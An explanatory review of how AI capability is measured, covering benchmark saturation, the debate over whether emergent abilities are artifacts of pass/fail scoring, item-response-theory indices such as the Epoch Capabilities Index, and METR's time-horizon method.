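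Hernández-Orallo argues that human performance is a poor endpoint for a test. In image recognition, people supply the correct labels, so a machine can beat the average person only because that person sometimes disagrees with the labels. Stopping at the human level also leaves researchers unable to measure progress beyond it. Scores on old and new tests are not directly comparable, so every replacement interrupts the record. Indices that link several tests try to solve this problem.

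The largest survey of this cycle, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), predates current systems. It covers 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision, only about half of which had results from three or more dates. It also groups 1,079 records of the best score over time by shape. In 460 of them the best score rose steadily, in 378 it levelled off early, and in 241 it stayed flat and then jumped. But a flat record does not prove that a test is exhausted, because researchers may have lost interest in it or the technology may have stalled for a while.

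*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation in 60 language benchmarks. Its index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap becomes too large to be chance. It was 0.7 or higher, which the paper classes as high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

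The count of 29 depends heavily on the number of questions used in the standard error formula. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. If a test has 10,000 questions and the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is about 0.8, so the test counts as highly saturated. With the full 10,000 in the formula, the index would be practically zero. When the researchers used the full number of questions on their data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count.

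Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, though this is partly a product of the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the test questions private made no difference, but the evidence is weak because the sample had only four private benchmarks. Tests written by experts were less saturated than other tests of similar age. One example the researchers gave was ARC-AGI, on which leading models have since scored close to the maximum.

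### Five score histories

On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Progress then almost stopped. In 2024 GPT-4o reached 88.7%, and a year later GPT-4.1 got 90.2%, about three points below the practical maximum. Lee notes that companies had stopped reporting MMLU by April 2026, presumably because scores were no longer improving. Artificial Analysis also replaced MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, along with two other saturated tests after Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 90.1%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

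GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, on which PhD-level experts score 69.7%, according to Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). Briefly's *OpenAI is clapping back at Google's Gemini 3 with a new GPT-5.2* reports that in December 2025 GPT-5.2 scored 92.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 91.9%, a gap of one question. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0%, and the lowest of the six models OpenAI compared scored 92.6%. On 198 questions, two equally good models could differ by almost five points through luck, so the test no longer separates these six, though OpenAI still publishes scores on it.

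**SWE-bench Verified.** The top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too. Claude Fable 5 reached 95% less than four months later, so the slowdown was not a fixed ceiling, although leaked answers make it hard to know how much of that gain was skill. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew the recommendation after four and a half months, on 8 July 2026 according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026).

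**Humanity's Last Exam.** Its designers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. The best score in mid-February 2026 was slightly lower, at 48.4%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model, from November 2026, scored 74.2% with tools. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because tools help. Claude Fable 5 got 55.5% in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* and 63.8% in OpenAI's table of scores with tools. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, so models can still improve on this test.

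**ARC-AGI.** The first version dates from 2019, and ARC Prize (2025) places the breakthrough on it in late 2024. The second version arrived in March 2025, and the launch scores that eWeek lists range from 0.0% to 1.3%. By December 2025, the top commercial model had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third version on 25 March 2026. It consists of simple games without instructions or stated goals. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The table shows later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

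| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.95% in just over five months. A new harness accounts for part of the final jump, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without it, eight times GPT-5.6's score. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. ARC Prize does not take the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small and have fixed rules. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation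 and of AI systems that improve themselves.

### What a saturated test is still good for

Saturation is sometimes good news. Akhtar and colleagues note that if scores on a valid test are near the ceiling, the models may simply have mastered the task. Such a test can still be used to check that a system meets a minimum standard. When a system has a 99% chance of passing, a pass gives only about 0.01 bits of information, but a failure gives 6.6 bits and is worth investigating. Saturated tests also separate the leaders from everyone else. Ten models on ARC Prize's list tie at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, listed in October 2026, scored 22.7%.

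Developers can also use a saturated test as a regression test, which checks that a new version has kept the old one's abilities. Chance moves scores near the ceiling very little, so on a 500-question test, a fall from 98% to 95% is more than chance would normally produce.

A saturated test also shows when systems reached a given level, if its scores were valid at the time. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, for example, rose late, and the rise coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. The date is less reliable for SWE-bench Verified, because leaked answers may have made it earlier by an unknown amount. Ott and colleagues warn that continued use of a saturated test can mislead, because the remaining gains come increasingly from fitting its peculiarities. This makes it a poor way to compare leading models, but it matters much less for a floor check, which tests only whether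 a system falls far short.

Researchers can sometimes keep an old test useful by measuring something other than the share of right answers. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person. The number of actions can keep falling after the score reaches 100%, but only until it reaches the minimum needed to solve each game.

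## How pass/fail scoring can make gradual progress look sudden

All-or-nothing scoring can hide progress at the bottom of a test's range, just as saturation hides it at the top. Models may improve for several generations while their scores stay near zero, so when the scores rise, the skill seems to have appeared suddenly. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of these jumps are real. The answer matters for safety because developers can't prepare for a dangerous ability that appears without warning.

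### The claim of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models." The paper measures size partly by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, and GPT-3 needed 175 billion to add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion clearly beat guessing.

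Failures by smaller models could also mislead researchers about larger ones. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed. Because scores at chance level show no trend to extrapolate, Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities from smaller models.

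A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where two models more than twice as large had failed, possibly because it had better training data. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on the model's training as well as on the skill.

### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

Suppose an answer needs 20 correct steps, and a model has the same independent chance p of getting each one right. The chance that the whole answer is right is p²⁰.

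| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right out of 20 | Whole answer right (5 steps) | Whole answer right (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 95% | 82% |

The weakest model gets 16 of 20 steps right, but it would fail almost every time if an evaluator scored only whole answers. From the first row to the last, the number of correct steps rises by about a quarter, while the number of correct answers rises about seventyfold.

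Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this effect produces many of the reported jumps. They started from the loss per token, where a token is a word, part of a word or a digit. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and it tends to fall smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting every token right in an answer of L tokens is then about exp(−L × loss). For a 20-token answer, a loss of 0.2 gives a probability of 2%, and halving the loss three times raises it to 14%, 37% and then 61%. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo admit is false, but they found that it reproduced the shape of the published curves.

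Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with 0.70 accuracy per step gets 0.08% of the 20-step answers right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test 92% of the time. Even at 0.80, an evaluator needs about 260 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Having few model sizes to test can also make progress look sudden. Schaeffer and his co-authors could test GPT-3 in only four sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so a gradual rise between those two would look like a sudden jump.

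### The same answers with a different metric

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues collected GPT-3's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When the correct answer had four or five digits, accuracy stayed near zero in the smaller models and then jumped in larger ones. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. On that metric, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got answers exactly right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

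Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by researchers. Of its 39 preferred metrics, only four showed emergent abilities that earlier researchers had labelled by hand. More than 92% of those abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option first. That share is weak evidence by itself, because many of the jumps will appear under any metric that many tasks use. Rescoring the same model's answers with a different metric is a better test. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

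Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose by applying harsh metrics to image models. Nobody had reported emergent abilities in these models before, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI explains that vision researchers don't use such metrics.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved in small models whose accuracy was still at chance. But on three tasks that required written answers, the jump remained under every metric BIG-Bench offered, including those that give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also disputes the rescored arithmetic results and denies that the jumps "evaporate" in them.

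A smooth curve can also be misleading. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, all three stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to giving the actual next token a probability of about 11%. On MMLU, the turning point remained when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

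The Brier score improved before the turning point, but that did not mean the models had learned more. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option gets an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by becoming less overconfident, without learning any answers. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the score did not get better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. This weakens the LaMDA evidence, since a smooth Brier curve alone does not prove that the small models were getting better at the task.

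### Usefulness and forecasting

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to sceptics, Wei argues that exact match is often what users care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and unhelpful. On this view, users see a real jump even if the underlying progress is gradual. A person who needs a 20-step calculation and can't check it will almost never get a usable answer from a model with 0.80 accuracy per step, but will get one about four times in five from a model with 0.99. Per-step accuracy matters more to someone who can check the work, because correcting one step in 20 is much easier than doing all 20.

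Wei agrees that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict the jump using results from smaller models, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports a similar objection from Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University. She called the abilities "still unpredictable" because Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain which metrics will jump or when.

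In the 20-step example, a forecaster who recorded per-step accuracies of 0.80 and 0.90 in two generations of models could see that the error rate had halved, guess 0.95 for the next generation and predict a whole-answer score of 36%. A forecaster with only the whole-answer scores, 1% and 12%, would have much less basis for a prediction. But the per-step forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the true accuracy per step turned out to be 0.94 or 0.96, the whole-answer score would be 29% or 44%. The forecaster also needs to have chosen the per-step measure before the jump and to know how steps combine into answers, and finding a smooth curve afterwards meets neither condition.

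### Whether abilities appear at predictable points

Research from 2025 and 2026 has directly tested whether abilities can be predicted, mostly on small models. Some of it supports the idea that abilities appear at a particular loss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that models of different sizes acquired the same recall abilities at about the same pretraining loss, except that the smallest model differed on one ability. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) replaced near-chance accuracies with the number of bits per byte a model needs to encode the correct answer. All its training runs then fell on a single curve when plotted against loss on held-out text.

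Predictions for individual tasks are less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that most tasks had no predictable relationship with scale, even when the training and validation text stayed the same. Some scores jumped, some had no trend and some got worse before improving. Both results can hold because the single curve came from scores averaged over several benchmarks, and averaging can smooth out irregularities in individual benchmarks.

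Chance also affects whether a model of a given size learns a skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned to add longer numbers than those in training and a group that had not. The two groups also appeared under a continuous error measure, so the pass/fail metric had not created them. As models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. A developer who trains only one large model may therefore be able to predict, at best, the probability that it will have the skill.

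Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, saw similar behaviour within single training runs. They trained language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size. In tasks such as repeating a sequence from earlier in the text, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. Larger models learned the skills earlier on average, and the jumps coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Copying the later attention patterns into the last version saved before the jump produced most of the ability, which is good evidence that the jump reflected a change inside the model. However, the researchers tested one prompt at a time, whereas a benchmark averages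 over many skills that may appear at different times.

An internal change of this kind can give advance warning. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 tiny models and tracked an internal component that forms before they learn to copy repeated sequences. The component predicted when each model would learn the skill a median of 975 training steps ahead, about 15% of the run, compared with 50 steps for the best rule based on training loss. But when Howe designed an artificial language in which the component was useful for something else, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs where copying could not develop. A rule that also required early signs of copying gave no false alarms. The method needs a known precursor for each ability, and nobody has identified one for most of the abilities that worry safety researchers.

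*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) offers the best answer so far to Wei's request for a smooth metric that is predictive. The researchers gave 18 reasoning models solutions written by stronger models and recorded the probability each model assigned to every token. From these probabilities they built 80 metrics, chose a combination using four benchmarks and tested it on two others. The combination's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.81 with their ranking by real scores, compared with 0.36 for ordinary text-prediction loss. In a separate experiment, the new metrics roughly halved the error in forecasts of accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold range of computing power. Because the researchers chose and tested the combination on different benchmarks, the ranking result avoids the objection to metrics picked afterwards.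 However, it does not show when a particular jump will happen, and no single metric did nearly as well as the combination.

### Partial credit, steps and probabilities

Partial credit shows progress that exact match misses, but the designer has to decide what counts as close. If the correct answer is 10,000, then 90,000 is one digit edit away and 9,999 is five edits away, although 9,999 is off by only 1. For some tasks, partial credit makes no sense. Wei and colleagues, for example, treated exact match as the only sensible metric for unscrambling a word.

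Scoring intermediate steps shows where a model fails, but the average step score is a poor guide to how many whole answers are correct. A model that gets 95% of steps right could get 0% of whole answers right, if every answer contains exactly one mistake, or 95%, if all the mistakes fall in one answer out of twenty. The 36% in the table is correct only if mistakes are independent. Step scores can also be too low when a model takes a valid route that the designer did not expect, or too high when the evaluator supplies the correct earlier steps, since in real use the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

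Scores based on a model's probabilities give the finest detail, because they show how close the model came to the right answer even when it got the question wrong. They require access to those probabilities, and they can improve because the model's confidence is better calibrated rather than because it is more skilled, as happened with the Brier score on MMLU. A related problem in multiple-choice tests is that the probabilities of the correct and wrong options can rise together. In three BIG-Bench tasks, larger models had lower loss on both, and the two separated only around the model size at which accuracy rose. Designers can catch this by reporting the probability of the correct option alongside those of the others.

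*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends further checks before anyone claims a jump, such as grouping questions by difficulty, varying the prompt and removing worked examples from it. Averages over training runs can also mislead, since a mean of 50% could come from a hundred models that each score about 50% or from fifty that succeed and fifty that fail.

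Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by choosing a strict metric and a smooth one before testing, reporting both, and publishing the models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore GPT-3 because anyone could query it, and LaMDA because BIG-Bench had released its outputs. For the other model families with claimed emergent abilities, neither the models nor their answers were public, so the researchers had only the published scores.

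## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

When a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, some models have often taken both, so their scores show how much harder the new one is. Item response theory uses that overlap to place all the models and benchmarks on one scale, even models that never took the same benchmark.

### A worked example

Suppose three models have taken one or both of two tests, each with a steepness of 1.

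| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not taken | 73% |

Each score converts to log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. With a steepness of 1, the log odds equal the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. Model A's log odds are 0 on the easy test and about −3 on the hard one, so the hard test is about 3 units harder. Model B's log odds are 2 and −1, also 3 units apart. B is 2 units ahead of A on both tests. If the hard test were twice as steep, B's lead on it would be 4 units.

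These are all distances, and scores can only determine distances. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would not change any predicted score, and neither would doubling them all and halving every test's steepness. The evaluator therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Here the zero is the easy test's difficulty, and the unit is chosen to give that test a steepness of 1. The hard test then has a difficulty of 3, model A an ability of 0 and model B an ability of 2.

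Model C scored 73% on the hard test, so its log odds there are 1 and its ability is 4. It never took the easy test, but the formula predicts that it would score 98%.

That prediction depends on the models that took both tests. If A and B had taken only the easy one, the gap in difficulty between the tests could be any size. If only one model took both, luck in its scores could also distort the scale. Suppose that model were A, and luck had raised its score on the hard test from 5% to 8%. The hard test would then appear to be 2.4 units harder than the easy one instead of 3. The estimated ability of C, and of any other model tested only on the hard one, would drop by 0.6 units even though their scores hadn't changed.

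### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted this kind of scale to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They treated each benchmark as a single item and used each model's average score on it, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Epoch AI had run some of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond. Scores on the others, such as MMLU, ARC-AGI and the computer security test Cybench, came from outside sources. The researchers dropped models tested on three or fewer benchmarks. They had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or about a fifth.

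The researchers set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. That left 253 values to estimate from those scores: an ability for each model, and a difficulty and steepness for every other benchmark. Real scores never agree as neatly as those in the example, so a program searched for the values that gave the smallest total squared error, with a small penalty for extreme values. GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. Using a different benchmark to set the scale changed the estimates very little.

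The fitted scores typically missed the real ones by about ten percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data as well as the logistic curve, so the data do not establish that the curve is S-shaped. The shape matters for whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains. The fitted abilities also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which was not used in the fit, while single benchmarks explained a median of 62%.

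The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same formula to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI describes rescaling the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This conversion makes one unit in the 2025 paper equal to about 24 points and would put GPT-4 at 125, close to Epoch AI's published 125.8. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a value is informative only when compared with those of other models. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

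How much a gain in ECI adds to a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's steepness. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but ARC-AGI is more than twice as steep. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

The current version of the index uses Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best fit. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, cites better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. The method assumes that scores vary most by chance around 50% and least near 0% and 100%. Epoch AI publishes the average of each AI model's plausible values and an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, if the statistical assumptions hold. It lists an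 AI model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment, fall between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative about ability.

The table gives scores that Epoch AI published for models released up to the end of 2025.

| Model | Release | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 91.4 | 65.6–100.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
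| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 | 149.0–157.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale. The other models' intervals describe their positions relative to those two, and are wide for old, weak models far below both. The intervals for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 mostly overlap, so their order is uncertain. Scores also move a little whenever Epoch AI refits the index with new data, even for models whose own results have not changed. For example, o1 has a score of 142.7 in another Epoch AI table.

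### Faster growth after April 2024

Epoch AI found that the top ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Ho and colleagues had found a break in the same month, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break, so either the date is imprecise or something else started the acceleration. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning.

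A break found in a trend may not be real. When Ho and colleagues simulated data in which progress never sped up, their method still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. The real data showed a 1.95-fold acceleration, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for a detection.

Evidence of acceleration is stronger when different measures agree. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, by 40% in October. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures and compared how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed acceleration: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. These three are probably not independent, since the ECI also includes mathematics benchmarks and developers may have trained their models for the skills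 that all three test.

### Anthropic's and METR's indices

Anthropic copied Epoch AI's code to build an internal version of the index, known as the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on Anthropic's report about its model Claude Mythos Preview, the method suits the company because it can estimate a model's ability from any subset of the tests. Anthropic can therefore add difficult tests without running them on every old model. Private tests are also less likely to leak, but outsiders cannot check them.

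Few scores connect Anthropic's tests with the public ones, so AECI and ECI values are not directly comparable. The worked example had the same weakness on a smaller scale. Commenters on Benjamin Todd's newsletter discussed a case where this mattered. On the AECI, Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, appeared to represent about six months of progress in 2.2 months. The same model was on trend in a chart by Ramez Naam, who had converted the AECI values into ECI points to compare Anthropic's models with OpenAI's and Google's. Both charts used the same results from Anthropic, so the difference came from the conversion and the choice of models for comparison.

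The tests on the AECI also share a bias. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR used the index to estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement.

METR also has its own index, the MCI, which appears alongside the time horizon in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update has a narrower purpose than the ECI. It reports METR's own evaluations of public models and concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research, whereas the ECI gathers scores from many evaluators on subjects as different as geography and software.

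### Rating what each task demands

Indices of this kind infer a test's difficulty from how well models do on it. Evaluators can instead judge difficulty from the task itself, before any model has attempted it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this with 18 rubrics, each defining levels of demand for one ability or kind of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, natural science or understanding other people's minds. GPT-4o rates every question from 0 to 5 on each rubric, according to *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the rubrics.

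A problem about train timetables might be rated 3 for quantitative reasoning, 2 for verbal comprehension and 0 for social science. After testing a model on many rated questions, an evaluator can see how its success rate falls as the rating on each rubric rises, which gives a profile of abilities instead of one figure. The evaluator can also use the ratings, together with one for how hard the answer is to guess, to predict whether the model will succeed on questions it has not attempted, including questions from other benchmarks.

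The ratings do not depend on which models took the test, so an evaluator can link an easy test to a hard one without models like A and B. They do depend on the rater, however. GPT-4o failed nearly all of Humanity's Last Exam, and a model may not be able to judge the demands of questions it cannot answer. The rubrics also describe abilities that are meaningful to people, which may not match what makes a task difficult for an AI system. For example, a rubric based on human difficulty could have put ARC-AGI's puzzles near the bottom of the scale.

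### One number for uneven abilities

A single index works well only if a model that is better at one thing tends to be better at everything. Ho and colleagues looked for exceptions by comparing models' actual scores with the scores their fit predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests working out where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. So two models with the same index score can differ considerably on a particular task, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

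Epoch AI's Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found that two numbers per model explained most of the differences in scores. One corresponded roughly to the general ability that the index measures. He called the other "Claudiness", meaning strength at coding but weakness at vision and mathematics.

Adding a second ability to the statistical model is straightforward in principle. Each benchmark gets two steepness values, one for each ability, and an AI model can make up for weakness in one ability with strength in the other. But this would add more than 200 unknown values to the original 253, leaving fewer than three scores for each unknown. Data on individual questions would help, because one benchmark can then supply hundreds of results per AI model. *BenchMIRT*, which the American non-profit institute Ai2 released in September 2026, uses question-level data to examine which capabilities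 each question measures.

Rubric profiles avoid the problem because they keep the abilities separate. But comparing the overall capability of two models, or plotting a single trend, still requires deciding how much weight to give each of the 18 scales.

### The choice of tests and the missing scores

The index uses benchmarks that enough models have been tested on and that report a score between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the result, even though the questions would be the same.

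To see how much the choice of benchmarks mattered, they dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times and refitted the scale each time. The median annual gain in the top score was 0.54 units, close to the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore does not come from a few unusual benchmarks. But random removal cannot reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share, because the remaining ones have it too.

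They also compared benchmarks whose results developers publish with benchmarks that developers do not mention. If companies were training towards the tests they advertise, models would look more capable on the first group. Models did look 0.12 units more capable on that group, which is two to three months of progress at recent rates, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. With only about ten recent benchmarks in each group, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

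Missing scores cause a different kind of error. Four-fifths of the table is empty, and the gaps are not random, because developers choose which results to publish and nobody has much reason to run old models on new tests. Epoch AI counters selective reporting by running some benchmarks itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish a model's score whether it is good or bad. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking both have an ECI of 145.3, but the interval is 13 points wide for the first and 6 for the second, probably because fewer informative scores are available for Qwen3-Max. At 14 points a year, the wider interval covers nearly a year of progress.

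To use rubrics to measure how a model does at each level of demand, an evaluator needs its result on every question, but developers often publish only the average.

### The need for harder tests

Epoch AI says the ECI has no maximum, and the formula allows any ability, however high. But a model's ability becomes hard to estimate once it answers nearly every question on the available tests correctly. In the worked example, models with abilities of 8 and 10 would score 99.3% and 99.9% on the hard test. On 100 questions, the two would usually get the same score or differ by one answer, even though their abilities are as far apart as those of A and B.

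The index includes a model only if it has four scores between 10% and 90%. By November 2026 the leading models had scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and all three versions of ARC-AGI, so none of those results would count towards the four. If harder benchmarks do not appear quickly enough, the index will have to leave out the most capable models.

New benchmarks have the opposite problem at first, because nearly every model scores close to zero. Small chance differences in score then have a large effect on the estimated difficulty. On a 1,000-question test with a steepness of 1, the estimated difficulty is 2.3 units higher if a model of a given ability gets one answer right than if it gets ten right. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A model that then does fairly well on one of them may look more capable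 than it is until other models catch up and their scores correct the estimate.

Evaluators can use rubrics to place a difficult question on the scale as soon as someone writes it, and its rating stays the same as models improve. They still need new tests, because once a model solves every available question rated 5, measuring its further progress takes harder questions and a level above 5.

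## Measuring capability by the length of task completed

METR's time horizon uses the same logistic curve as the ECI but measures a model's ability in familiar units, minutes or hours, because METR sets each task's difficulty in advance as the time a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve gives it an even chance of success.

### Timing people

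METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, according to a METR note from March 2026. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems, and take people from about a minute to 30 hours. Another 66 are single steps in a programmer's work, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password, and take seconds. The last five are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. A program scores every attempt.

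METR pays contractors to do the longer tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the other contractors. METR's own staff time the short steps on a special web page, because the usual set-up adds seconds to each attempt.

The time assigned to a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of all n times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted the AI models' results better. In a January note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors estimates that the ordinary mean would make the average time about 25% longer.

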